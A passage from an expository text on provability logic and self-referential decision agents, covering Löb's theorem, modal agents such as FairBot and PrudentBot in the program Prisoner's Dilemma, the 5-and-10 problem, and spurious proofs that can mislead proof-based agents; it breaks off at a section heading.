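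A generalised lemma handles several sentences at once. Given two formulas F₁(x, y) and F₂(x, y), there are sentences G₁ and G₂ such that PA proves G₁ ↔ F₁(⌜G₁⌝, ⌜G₂⌝) and G₂ ↔ F₂(⌜G₁⌝, ⌜G₂⌝). This is useful when an agent and a world, or two players, refer to each other. F₁ and F₂ may also have other free variables, which G₁ and G₂ then keep, so an agent can be a formula that refers to itself and still takes an input.

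### A formula for "provable"

The formula for provability has the same structure as Run. Checking a proof is routine, so there is a formula Prf(w, x) meaning that w codes a PA proof of the sentence with code x. The provability predicate adds an unlimited search:

Prov(x): for some w, Prf(w, x)

The usual abbreviation for Prov(⌜S⌝) is □S, read "box S" or "S is provable". *The Unprovability of Consistency* calls the notation a little misleading, because □S contains the numeral for S's code rather than S itself.

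This causes trouble when an agent asks whether, for some u, PA proves "if A() = 10, then U() = u". The numeral for a sentence's code can't contain a variable u. The formula must instead use another substitution function to refer to the code of the sentence with u replaced by the numeral for its value. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, left this step implicit, and a reader objected that his definition wasn't a formula of arithmetic. Nisan replied by writing out the substitution.

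Truth would be more convenient than provability, but Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines it. If True(x) were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence G equivalent to "not True(⌜G⌝)", so G would be true if and only if it was not true.

Reasoning within PA about PA's own proofs requires three facts about the box, called the derivability conditions. The arrow → means "if ..., then ...".

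| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If PA proves S, then PA proves □S | PA can confirm that its theorems are provable |
| D2 | PA proves □(S → T) → (□S → □T) | PA proves that if "if S, then T" and S are both provable, so is T |
| D3 | PA proves □S → □□S | PA proves that if S is provable, then "S is provable" is provable too |

D1 holds because a proof of S has a code w, and PA can prove by calculation that w codes a proof of S. D2 holds because adding T as a final line after proofs of S → T and S gives a proof of T, and PA can express this operation on codes.

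D3 is D1 with the argument carried out inside PA. It is by far the hardest of the three to prove, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that the details take about a dozen pages. Bailitis defined a provability predicate in the proof-checking program Coq and verified D1 and D2 for it, but left D3 for future work.

Hilbert and Bernays stated an earlier version of these conditions in 1939, and Löb simplified it in 1955. The conditions hold for the standard predicate built from Prf, but they fail for some formulas that are true of exactly the same sentences, as we will see when we check the translation. Formulas that don't express provability can also satisfy them. For example, "x codes a sentence" satisfies all three, because PA can prove that any given sentence is a sentence.

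### Löb's theorem

The list doesn't include □S → S, "if S is provable, then S". We believe every sentence of this form, since we believe that whatever PA proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □S → S only if it also proves S.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then its "if" part holds, so Santa Claus exists. But that is exactly what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because it can't express "true". Löb's proof uses "provable" instead, and the assumption that PA proves □S → S allows the step from "S is provable" to S.

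So assume that PA proves □S → S. Applied to the formula "Prov(x) → S", the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → S). PA then proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → S), by the diagonal lemma
2. □(L → (□L → S)), from line 1 by D1
3. □L → □(□L → S), from line 2 by D2
4. □L → (□□L → □S), from line 3 by D2
5. □L → □□L, by D3
6. □L → □S, from lines 4 and 5
7. □L → S, from line 6 and the assumption □S → S
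8. L, from line 7 and the diagonal lemma
9. □L, from line 8 by D1
10. S, from lines 7 and 9

D1 applies only to sentences that PA has proved. It gives □L at line 9 because line 8 is a theorem. If we had only assumed L, we couldn't have concluded □L.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows directly from Löb's theorem. Let S be "0 = 1". Since PA refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. The same result limits how far an agent can trust its own theory, or a successor that uses that theory, which matters for machines that rewrite themselves.

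PA can also prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself:

□(□S → S) → □S

Lines 1 to 6 don't depend on the assumption that PA proves □S → S, so PA proves □L → □S for every S. Together with line 6, □S → S implies □L → S, which is equivalent to L. So PA proves (□S → S) → L. By D1 and D2, PA then proves □(□S → S) → □L, and by line 6 it proves □(□S → S) → □S.

### An agent that acts if it can prove that it acts

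The simplest agent that refers to its own proofs is a sentence A for which PA proves A ↔ □A. The agent acts if A is true. The equivalence alone seems to allow A to be either provable and true or unprovable and false. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked which holds for such sentences. Löb's theorem shows that A is provable, because PA proves □A → A. Since PA is sound, A is true and the agent acts.

A program P can do the same by searching all PA proofs for one of "P() = 1" and returning 1 if it finds one. PA proves that if such a proof exists, P returns 1, because the search would eventually reach it. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P() = 1, so P finds a proof and halts. As in the 5-and-10 problem, searching for a proof avoids the endless regress of a program that runs itself.

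Two programs can also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S and, by Löb's theorem, S. The FairBots needn't have the same text, unlike copies of Howard's program, because the argument depends only on what they do.

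Now consider a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ not □B. If PA proved B, it would also prove □B by D1 and "not □B" by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, B is unprovable. That is what "not □B" means, so B is true, and the agent acts even though PA can't prove that it does.

Using D1 to D3, PA can formalize the argument just given and prove that if B is provable, PA is inconsistent. It also proves the converse, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including B. So PA proves that the agent acts if and only if PA is consistent. But if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the agent acts.

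### Searching for a proof and stating that there is one

A program Q that corresponds to B would search for a proof that it acts, decline to act if it found one, and act if there was none. Without a limit on its search, Q can find a proof, but it can never establish that there is none. If Q found a proof of "Q() = 1", it would return 0, and PA would prove both Q() = 1 and Q() = 0. So if PA is consistent, Q finds no proof and runs forever. B is true but Q never acts, whereas P matched A only because there was a proof to find.

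If PA is consistent, no program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. Suppose some program could. Then PA could represent the program by a formula D(x), and PA would prove D(⌜S⌝) for every provable S and "not D(⌜S⌝)" for every other S. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "not D(⌜G⌝)". If G is provable, PA proves both D(⌜G⌝) and its negation, so PA is inconsistent. If G is unprovable, PA proves "not D(⌜G⌝)" and therefore proves G, which is a contradiction.

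B alone is computable, because it has a single truth value and the program "return 1" matches it. Uncomputability can arise when a formula has a free variable and so covers infinitely many decisions. Nisan's agent is of this kind. Its inputs are the Gödel number of a world and an index that identifies the player, and its output is "cooperate" or "defect". He first wrote a definition that depends on what PA proves about a given agent, then used the diagonal lemma to make the definition refer to the agent it defines. He originally described the function he started from as computable, but withdrew this in the comments because computing it would require deciding whether certain sentences are theorems. The agent is still definable, since a formula fixes what it does in every world, but there may be no program that computes its choices.

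One way to turn such a formula into a program is to give the program an oracle, as Slepnev does in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, grew out of Wei Dai's 2009 post.) The oracle reports whether a given program halts. The program can also use it to find out whether a statement S is provable, because a search for a proof of S halts if and only if S has a proof. S can describe the agent that uses the oracle without circularity, because the search is an ordinary program that never calls the oracle.

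*From halting oracles to modal logic* notes that programs with an oracle still have a Run formula. But PA can no longer confirm every finished run by calculation. When the oracle answers "no", the run includes the claim that some search never ends, and PA may be unable to prove that claim. So an agent can return 10 without PA proving A() = 10. Slepnev counts this as an advantage, because the agent's action is determined but its own theory can't prove in advance what it will be.

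The other way is to limit the length of the proofs, as Slepnev's 2010 agent does. In his post on oracles, he objects that the limit is an arbitrary number in the agent's code that the description of the world doesn't determine. Löb's theorem also needs a separate argument for proofs of limited length, given later.

Assuming that PA is sound, the versions compare as follows:

| | Acts if PA proves that it acts | Acts unless PA proves that it acts |
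|---|---|---|
| Formula | Acts, and PA proves it | Acts, but PA can't prove it |
| Program with unlimited search | Acts, and PA proves it | Runs for ever |
| Program with an oracle | Acts, and PA proves it | Acts, but PA can't prove it |
| Program with limited search | Acts if the limit is high enough | Acts, and PA proves it, but only with proofs beyond the limit |

### When proofs are programs

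In type theory, another foundation for mathematics, proofs and programs are the same objects. A statement is a type, which describes what a program produces, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. For example, a proof of S → T is a program that turns any proof of S into a proof of T. Every program has to halt, because otherwise an endless loop could count as a proof of anything.

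Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein read Löb's theorem as a claim about interpreters. □S is the type of program texts that prove S, so a program of type □S → S is an interpreter that takes such a text and returns the result of running it. By Löb's theorem, a language with an interpreter for programs of type S already has a program of type S. If the theorem applies to a language, then, the language can't have an interpreter for a type with no programs, the counterpart of "0 = 1". It therefore can't contain an interpreter for all of its own programs.

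A modified Python quine gives the counterpart of A ↔ □A. The template still reconstructs the whole text, but the program applies □ to it instead of printing it. The same can be tried with truth by replacing □ in the Santa Claus sentence with a function that evaluates the text. Evaluating the text then requires evaluating the same text again, so the program loops forever where Curry's paradox gives a contradiction.

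They formalise three versions of Löb's theorem in Agda, a language for writing and checking proofs. The shortest takes 12 lines. It adds the theorem to a very small language as a basic rule and shows that the language stays consistent, but it doesn't show that the theorem holds in every language. A longer version assumes that quines exist and derives the theorem, and another assumes only that the language can quote its own terms. The language Fω does have an interpreter for itself, and they trace this to how the interpreter represents programs. It doesn't encode their types separately, so it has no text that corresponds to the statement S.

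## Calculating an agent's behaviour with the logic of provability

So far, each self-referring agent has needed its own argument. The argument for the agent that acts if it can prove that it acts used Löb's theorem, and the argument for the agent that acts unless it can prove this used a version of Gödel's reasoning. For a large class of agents, a short calculation can replace these arguments. The calculation starts with a second translation, from arithmetic into modal logic, a much smaller language that keeps only provability and logical words such as "not" and "if".

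### From arithmetic to boxes

In this language a letter such as p stands for a whole sentence of arithmetic, for example "A() = 1". The constants *true* and *false* stand for sentences such as 0 = 0 and 0 = 1. The box still means "PA proves", so □false means that PA is inconsistent. The formula for the agent that acts if it can prove that it acts becomes p ↔ □p, which no longer contains the machine states, Gödel numbers or beta function.

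The logic for reasoning in this language is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its axioms are all the formulas that hold because of the logical words alone, such as "p or not p", and two kinds of formula about the box:

- □(p → q) → (□p → □q)
- □(□p → p) → □p

The logic of provability has two rules. From p and p → q we may infer q, and if p is a theorem, so is □p. The second rule is D1. The first axiom is D2, and the second axiom is Löb's theorem in the form that PA proves about itself.

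D3 (□p → □□p) is missing because it follows from the rest. Let q be "p and □p". If p holds, then □q → q holds, because □q implies □p, and p and □p together make q. By D1 and D2, □p therefore implies □(□q → q). Löb's axiom turns this into □q, which implies □□p.

A theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA whatever sentences of arithmetic we put in for its letters. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976. If PA proves every sentence we can get from a modal formula in this way, GL proves the formula. So GL contains every general law of provability that this language can express and PA can prove. The formula □p → p is not a theorem of GL, because PA doesn't prove it for every p. PA proves it when p is 0 = 0, but only because PA proves 0 = 0, and doesn't prove it when p is 0 = 1. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, which means that a procedure can tell for any modal formula whether it is a theorem.

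### Why the equations have one solution

A self-referring agent is written as an equation such as p ↔ □p, with the same letter on both sides. Such an equation may have no solution, or it may have solutions that differ in truth value. In arithmetic, the formula "x < 3000" had both true and false sentences as solutions. In modal logic, every sentence solves p ↔ p, and none solves p ↔ not p.

If every p on the right side is inside a box, any two solutions are provably equivalent. Suppose that p and r are both solutions, and let E be the sentence p ↔ r. If E is provable, then replacing p with r inside a box doesn't change the truth value of the boxed part. The right sides of the two equations differ only inside boxes, so they have the same truth value. Therefore p and r also have the same truth value, which means E is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □E → E. By Löb's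 theorem, PA then proves E.

The diagonal lemma gives a solution in arithmetic. By the fixed-point theorem of GL, there is also always a solution that is a modal formula without p. When the right side is a single box, we find this formula by replacing each p inside the box with *true*. From p ↔ □p we get □true, which is equivalent to *true*, so that agent acts. From p ↔ □(not p) we get □(not true), or □false. This second agent acts if it can prove that it doesn't act, so it acts only if PA is inconsistent.

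### The table of levels

For more complicated equations, it is easier to fill in a table. The rules are:

- At level 0, every boxed sentence counts as true.
- At each later level, a boxed sentence is true if its content was true at all lower levels, and false otherwise.
- Words such as "not" and "if" work as usual within each level.

The agent acts if its column settles on true. Here are the two agents just discussed, together with the earlier agent that acts unless it can prove that it acts:

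| Level | p ↔ □p | p ↔ □(not p) | p ↔ not □p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
| 1 | true | false | true |
| 2 | true | false | true |
| Behaviour | acts | doesn't act | acts |

In the middle column, the box is true at level 0 by the first rule, so p is true there. At every later level, the box requires "not p" to have been true at level 0. It wasn't, so the box and p are both false at those levels.

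The boxes let us fill in the table one row at a time, because the value of a boxed sentence depends only on lower levels. We couldn't fill in even the first row for p ↔ not p, which has no box.

The rule for level 0 comes from the non-standard models of PA, some of which contain an extra element that "codes" a proof of 0 = 1. In such a model, PA counts as inconsistent and every sentence as provable. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so □false is false and □□false is true. In general, a sentence with n boxes in front of *false* is true at levels 0 to n − 1 and false from level n on. If PA is sound, all of these sentences are false of the natural numbers. The standard model therefore lies beyond every numbered level, and a column's final value is the actual truth value.

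Every column eventually stops changing. Once a boxed sentence becomes false, it stays false, so each boxed sentence changes at most once. If no boxed sentence changes from one row to the next, nothing changes afterwards. The values for an equation with four different boxed sentences therefore stop changing by level 4.

We can also read off what different theories prove. PA proves a sentence if its column is true at every level. PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves it if the column is true from level 1 on. PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, proves it if the column is true from level 2 on. So PA can't prove that the agent in the middle column doesn't act, but PA+1 can.

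This simple list of levels is enough only when the equations determine every letter. Testing a general law, whose letters could stand for anything, may require levels that branch. Logicians call these arrangements Kripke frames, which *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes as directed graphs of possible worlds.

### FairBot

The best-known use of this method is for the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, define a modal agent by a formula in which every letter is inside a box. The letters may describe only how the opponent acts towards the agent itself and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. An agent with an empty list has rank 0, an agent whose list contains only rank-0 agents has rank 1 at most, and so on, which prevents the definitions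 from going in circles. (Agents that maximise a payoff, which come later, can use similar equations, as in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*.)

The simplest modal agents are CooperateBot, whose formula is *true*, and DefectBot, whose formula is *false*. FairBot, as before, cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does. When two FairBots meet, let p be "the first FairBot cooperates" and q be "the second FairBot cooperates". Then:

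- p ↔ □q
- q ↔ □p

At level 0 both boxes are true, so both FairBots cooperate. At level 1 each box is true because the other FairBot cooperates at level 0, and the same reasoning applies at every later level. Both columns are true at every level, so PA proves that the two FairBots cooperate, as the earlier argument from Löb's theorem also showed.

Two FairBots cooperate because both search for proofs of cooperation, although mutual defection seems just as consistent informally, since neither would cooperate if neither found a proof. CupodBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. With no limit on proofs, two CupodBots have the equations p ↔ not □(not q) and q ↔ not □(not p). At level 0 the boxes are true, so both defect. That makes the boxes true at level 1, so they defect again, and the same reasoning applies at every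 higher level. CupodBot therefore defects against its own copy, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot.

When FairBot plays CupodBot, it cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 on, while CupodBot does the opposite. So FairBot defects against an opponent that cooperates. For versions with a limit on proof length, the outcome was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues proved that it is the same in their proof system.

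Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and what PA proves is true. This argument uses □q → q, which is not a law of GL, so it depends on our belief that PA is sound.

Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs from axioms that contradict each other. For example, one might use PA plus "PA is inconsistent", and the other PA+1, which is PA plus "PA is consistent". A statement is provable from PA plus an extra axiom exactly when PA proves "if the axiom holds, then the statement holds", so the equations are p ↔ □(□false → q) and q ↔ □(not □false → p). Both columns are again true at every level.

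But the first of these FairBots is exploitable. Suppose it meets an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. The FairBot proves from its false axiom that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and the opponent defects.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever its opponent does. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault, arguing that almost anything can be described as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. In their deliberately silly example, a cold virus could "choose" to mutate and make you much sicker but doesn't, and nobody thinks you should repay it by infecting your friends.

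No agent of rank 0 can defect against CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. A rank-0 formula depends only on how the opponent treats the agent, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

PrudentBot therefore tests its opponent on a third party. It cooperates if two conditions hold:

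1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

If q is "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot" and r is "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", PrudentBot's equation is

p ↔ □q and □(not □false → not r)

Suppose the opponent is FairBot. Then q ↔ □p, and r ↔ □false, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, and that is false. The table is:

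| Level | r: FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | not □false → not r | p: PrudentBot cooperates | q: FairBot cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |

At level 0, r is true, but so is □false, which makes the "if" part of the conditional in the third column false and the conditional true. At later levels, the conditional is true because r is false. The second condition is therefore always met, so the equations reduce to those of two FairBots and both agents cooperate.

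Against CooperateBot, q and r are both simply *true*:

| Level | not □false → not r | p: PrudentBot cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | false |
| 3 | false | false |

PrudentBot defects, as it should. Its column doesn't settle until level 2, so PA+1 can't prove that it defects here, but PA+2 can.

FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA would have to prove its own consistency to show that no such proof exists, so PrudentBot needs PA+1 for its second condition. With plain PA, that condition would be □(not r). Since r is true at level 0, □(not r) is false from level 1 on. PrudentBot would then defect from level 1 and FairBot from level 2.

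The same happens when this weaker PrudentBot plays against a copy of itself. Using PA+1 for both conditions doesn't help, because proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot then requires PA+2, so the theory used for the second condition has to be stronger than the one used for the first. With the original formula, PrudentBot's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □false, just as FairBot's is, so PrudentBot passes its own test and cooperates with itself.

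### Small differences in the formula

Agents with similar descriptions can have the same formula or importantly different ones. Andrew Critch has suggested a FairBot that cooperates if its opponent would cooperate assuming that FairBot does. One way to write this is p ↔ □(□p → q). The condition □(□p → q) is equivalent to FairBot's usual condition, □q, although it looks weaker because the proof may assume □p. □q implies it because □p → q follows from q, and Löb's axiom gives the other direction. *Is there only one FairBot?* found several such definitions to be equivalent, and asked whether FairBot is the only rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself.

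A commenter who worked on the question with the AI model Claude answered yes if boxes can't be nested, and no otherwise. The counterexample is p ↔ □□q, an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates.

The comment was not reviewed, but the table confirms its main claim. Two of these agents cooperate at every level, but PrudentBot defects against this agent. The agent's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □□false, which is still true at level 1, so PA+1 can't prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for its second condition would cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that, in general, using a much stronger theory for that condition lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

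Some opponents are too slow, however strong the theory. Barasz and colleagues define WaitFairBot for each number K. It defects at levels 0 to K, and at a later level it cooperates if its opponent's column has been true from level K up to that point. CooperateBot passes this test. But for any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot, we can choose K so large that X's column against DefectBot has settled by level K.

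WaitFairBot's entries match DefectBot's up to level K. X's entry at level K depends only on lower levels, so X defects there, as it would against DefectBot. WaitFairBot then defects at every later level. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot therefore misses a chance of mutual cooperation with some WaitFairBot.

A stronger result also rules out a best modal agent. If two modal agents ever act differently against the same modal opponent, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they had no formal way to exclude such opponents. They left open whether some weaker standard of optimality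 would work.

### What the translation leaves out

Two modal agents with the same formula act alike, even if they use different programming languages or Gödel numberings. Howard's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, isn't a modal agent, because a modal agent treats any two opponents alike if PA proves that they always act alike.

Results about modal agents can fail when the opponent is not a modal agent. JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents it acts exactly as FairBot does, so none of them can exploit it. But another program could compare its opponent's source code with FairBot's and cooperate only if the two are identical. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, and the program defects. Anyone who claims that a modal agent is safe therefore has to specify which opponents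 the claim covers.

The language also has no "for every" or "for some". An agent can check how its opponent treats DefectBot, but it can't require that the opponent be unexploitable, since that is a claim about all possible opponents. Barasz and colleagues would like to study an agent that cooperates with anyone it can prove to be both unexploitable and cooperative, and they list how to handle such agents as an open problem. When there are finitely many possibilities, we can replace "for some" with a list joined by "or", but we can't do this for an agent with infinitely many possible payoffs.

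The formulas also leave out proof length and running time. □p is true if any proof of p exists, even one too long to write down. The calculation is fast because it doesn't involve searching for the proof. The PrudentBot match above took only three rows. A program that searches for proofs might take an impractical amount of time to reach the same result, or never reach it. For example, a FairBot program with an unlimited search would run for ever against DefectBot, although the FairBot formula defects. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* thought it would be simpler to define agents as programs, and noted that the formulas don't really settle what happens when an agent never halts. Versions with a limit on proof length, which come later, do halt.

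A program could fill in the table instead of searching for proofs, but it would need its opponent's modal formula, and the opponent supplies only source code. Finding a formula that correctly describes that code is a separate problem. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and don't claim that real agents will cooperate this way.

Computers have checked parts of the theory. Two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote a program that confirmed its results. A. M. Berns wrote *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026), a library for the proof assistant Lean. According to Duclaux and colleagues, its ModalAgents component formalizes the 2014 paper's modal agents with unlimited provability. The component has no proof lengths and no evaluator for running programs, so Lean has checked reasoning about the agents' formulas there, but not the behaviour of programs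 with a limited search.

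## Choosing an action by proof, and how misleading conditionals arise

FairBot and PrudentBot look for proofs of one or two fixed sentences. An agent that maximizes its payoff can't use a fixed list of sentences, because the payoffs depend on the world it is in. Slepnev's agent in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* therefore collects every conditional of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u" that it can prove within its length limit, and returns the action *a* from the conditional with the largest *u*.

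Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. A player may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has put 1,000,000 dollars in the closed box if it expects the player to take that box alone, and has otherwise left it empty. As a program, the world calls A twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice:

```
U():
    if A() = 1: closed = 1000000, otherwise closed = 0
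    if A() = 1: return closed
    if A() = 2: return closed + 1000
```

To prove a conditional about action 1, we suppose A() = 1, and the supposition applies to both calls to A(). So "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" both have short proofs, and the agent takes the closed box alone.

### What soundness guarantees

Suppose an agent returns 10 because it has proved "if A() = 10, then U() = 10". If its theory is sound, that conditional is true. The "if" part is also true, because the agent did return 10, so the agent receives the payoff it expected, U() = 10. The same reasoning applies in any world, however the agent found its proof.

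The agent has no such guarantee for the actions it doesn't take. One commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a world where action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and an agent that relies on a module to estimate the probability of statements. The module assigns 99% probability to both "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". The agent takes action 2 and receives 5. Both statements are then true, but the first is true only because the agent didn't take action 1. Testing the module's accuracy would therefore reveal no error, even though the module led the agent to receive 995 less than it could have. Proofs can be used to mislead an agent in the same way, because soundness only requires theorems to be true.

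Slepnev's rule is partly protected against misleading conditionals because it takes the largest u. Suppose PA proved, well within the length limit, that the agent doesn't take the 10. A line or two more would prove the misleading "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", but also "if A() = 10, then U() = 1,000,000". The agent would use the larger figure and return 10, so PA would have proved something false. An agent that stops searching early, or notes only one payoff for each action, loses this protection.

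### The derivation

The agent that Demski and Garrabrant use to show the failure searches for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form

(if A() = 5, then U() = x) and (if A() = 10, then U() = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x larger than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. The world is the usual one, which pays 5 for the 5 and 10 for the 10. Let S be the sentence

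if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0.

Here x is 5 and y is 0, so a proof of S is enough to make the agent take the 5. PA proves each of these lines:

1. □S → A() = 5, from the program of A
2. A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the program of U
3. A() = 5 → not A() = 10, because outputs are unique
4. not A() = 10 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0), by logic alone
5. A() = 5 → S, from lines 2, 3 and 4
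6. □S → S, from lines 1 and 5
7. S, from line 6 by Löb's theorem
8. □S, from line 7 by D1
9. A() = 5, from lines 1 and 8

So the agent takes the 5, and everything it has proved is true. PA also proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" from the program of U. Together with S, this implies that the agent doesn't take the 10, which is true.

When the search has a length limit, line 1 holds only for proofs of S short enough for the search to reach, so Demski and Garrabrant claim the result only for a search that runs long enough. They also point out that more thinking won't correct the error, and that a longer search only makes it more certain that the agent finds S.

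Provability logic shows what has happened. Treat A as a formula, with no limit on proofs. PA proves that taking the 10 pays 10, so "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" amounts to "the agent doesn't take the 10", and S is equivalent to A() = 5. Two other sentences have x larger than y, but each of them rules out both actions, so PA proves them only if it is inconsistent, in which case it proves S too. If p stands for "A() = 5", the agent's equation is

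p ↔ □p

In this world, the program amounts to the instruction "take the 5 if you can prove that you take the 5", even though it looks like a comparison of payoffs. It is therefore the same as the earlier agent that acts if it can prove that it acts.

### The line that depends on the search

The derivation is open to attack at line 1. Demski and Garrabrant also published the argument online as *Decision Theory* (2018), where a reader asked why it doesn't also prove that the agent takes the 10. Let T be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 0, and if A() = 10, then U() = 10". If the agent took the 10, T would be true. But this agent takes the 10 only if it finds no proof that favours the 5, so a proof of T doesn't make it take the 10. For the same argument to work with T, PA would have to prove that a proof of T rules out a proof of S. That is true if PA is consistent, but PA can't prove its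 own consistency. Demski answered that the asymmetry comes from the agent's code, and he and Garrabrant admit in the survey that they "slightly cheated" by making the 10 the default.

A fairer agent would stop at the first proof of either kind and take whichever action it favours. Line 1 then requires more than the existence of a proof of S. PA has to prove that the agent would reach this proof before the proof of any rival, and there is an obvious rival:

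if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 10.

This follows from the program of U in a few lines, so an agent that tries short proofs first finds the proof and takes the 10. S is then false, so a sound theory cannot prove it. Demski and Garrabrant agree that this agent takes the 10.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* presents the objection as a dilemma. If the agent acts on whichever proof comes first, PA can't prove line 1, because it would have to prove that no contrary proof comes earlier, and the obvious way to do that assumes consistency. If the agent looks only for a proof of S, line 1 is provable, but the agent's design then lets it take only the 5 or nothing, so its taking the 5 is unsurprising. According to the post, the argument seems compelling because "S is provable" and "the agent finds a proof of S" sound alike.

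The objection is correct that the derivation doesn't apply to proof-searching agents in general. A commenter who replied under the post barely disputes this, and treats the 5-and-10 problem as a test for decision algorithms. The test is to suppose that the agent took the 5 and work out what its reasoning would be like. Many algorithms pass, and some have to be changed before anyone can run the test on them.

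### A valid proof from someone else

The dilemma does not cover an agent that gets its proofs from an outside source. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post had suggested that such an agent would be more realistic, since it could learn from game theory books instead of finding every proof itself. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, showed how a supplier of proofs can mislead such an agent.

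The agent A(P) receives a proof P and checks it. If P proves that some action is the best, A takes that action, and otherwise it decides in some other way. P can't contain a statement about A(P), because it would have to contain its own text. So a separate program Q produces the proof, and the statements mention A(Q()):

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that
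       "if A(Q()) = a, then U() = u, and
        if not, then U() is at most u": return a
    otherwise: decide some other way
```

A requires P to show what an action yields and that no other action yields more. Action 1 is the worse action here, so it should fail this requirement.

Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1, then U() = 5, and if not, then U() is at most 5". Q searches through all proofs until it finds one of X, then returns it. Q and X refer to each other, which the recursion theorem allows. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, A confirms that it is valid and returns 1, and U returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false. PA can therefore prove that if X is provable, X is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and A takes 5 instead of 10.

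No rival proof can interfere, because Q ignores every proof that doesn't end in X, and A receives only what Q returns. Q is certainly rigged, but A checks everything it receives against a sound theory and still makes the wrong choice. In a comment, Nesov attributed the danger to Q rejecting the natural arguments and A acting on the one it gets. With a different X, the same method would lead A to any other action, since X only has to be true once A has taken the action X recommends.

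Slepnev concluded that an agent can't rely on a source of proofs just because all of them are valid. He also thought a bad source could arise by accident. Suppose U performs a long calculation before it returns 10. A natural proof that the other action yields 10 has to follow the calculation to its end, but a misleading proof can skip it because it relies on the agent never reaching that branch. So a search that tries short proofs first, or starts with the actions that seem easiest to reason about, might find the misleading proof first. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about worlds that are hard to predict. A good choice isn't evidence of good reasoning, because the misleading proof would lead the agent to the right action if the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10.

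But this accident remains a conjecture for an ordinary search. A reader, orthonormal, asked whether anyone could write a world in which an agent that searches proofs in order of length is certain to find a misleading one first, and Slepnev didn't know. Another reader, gRR, proposed several such worlds, but Slepnev kept finding gaps, starting with the familiar one that the agent "could find a different proof earlier". Checking every shorter proof by brute force doesn't help, because the written-out check is, as before, longer than the proofs it covers.

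### When the agent knows its search order

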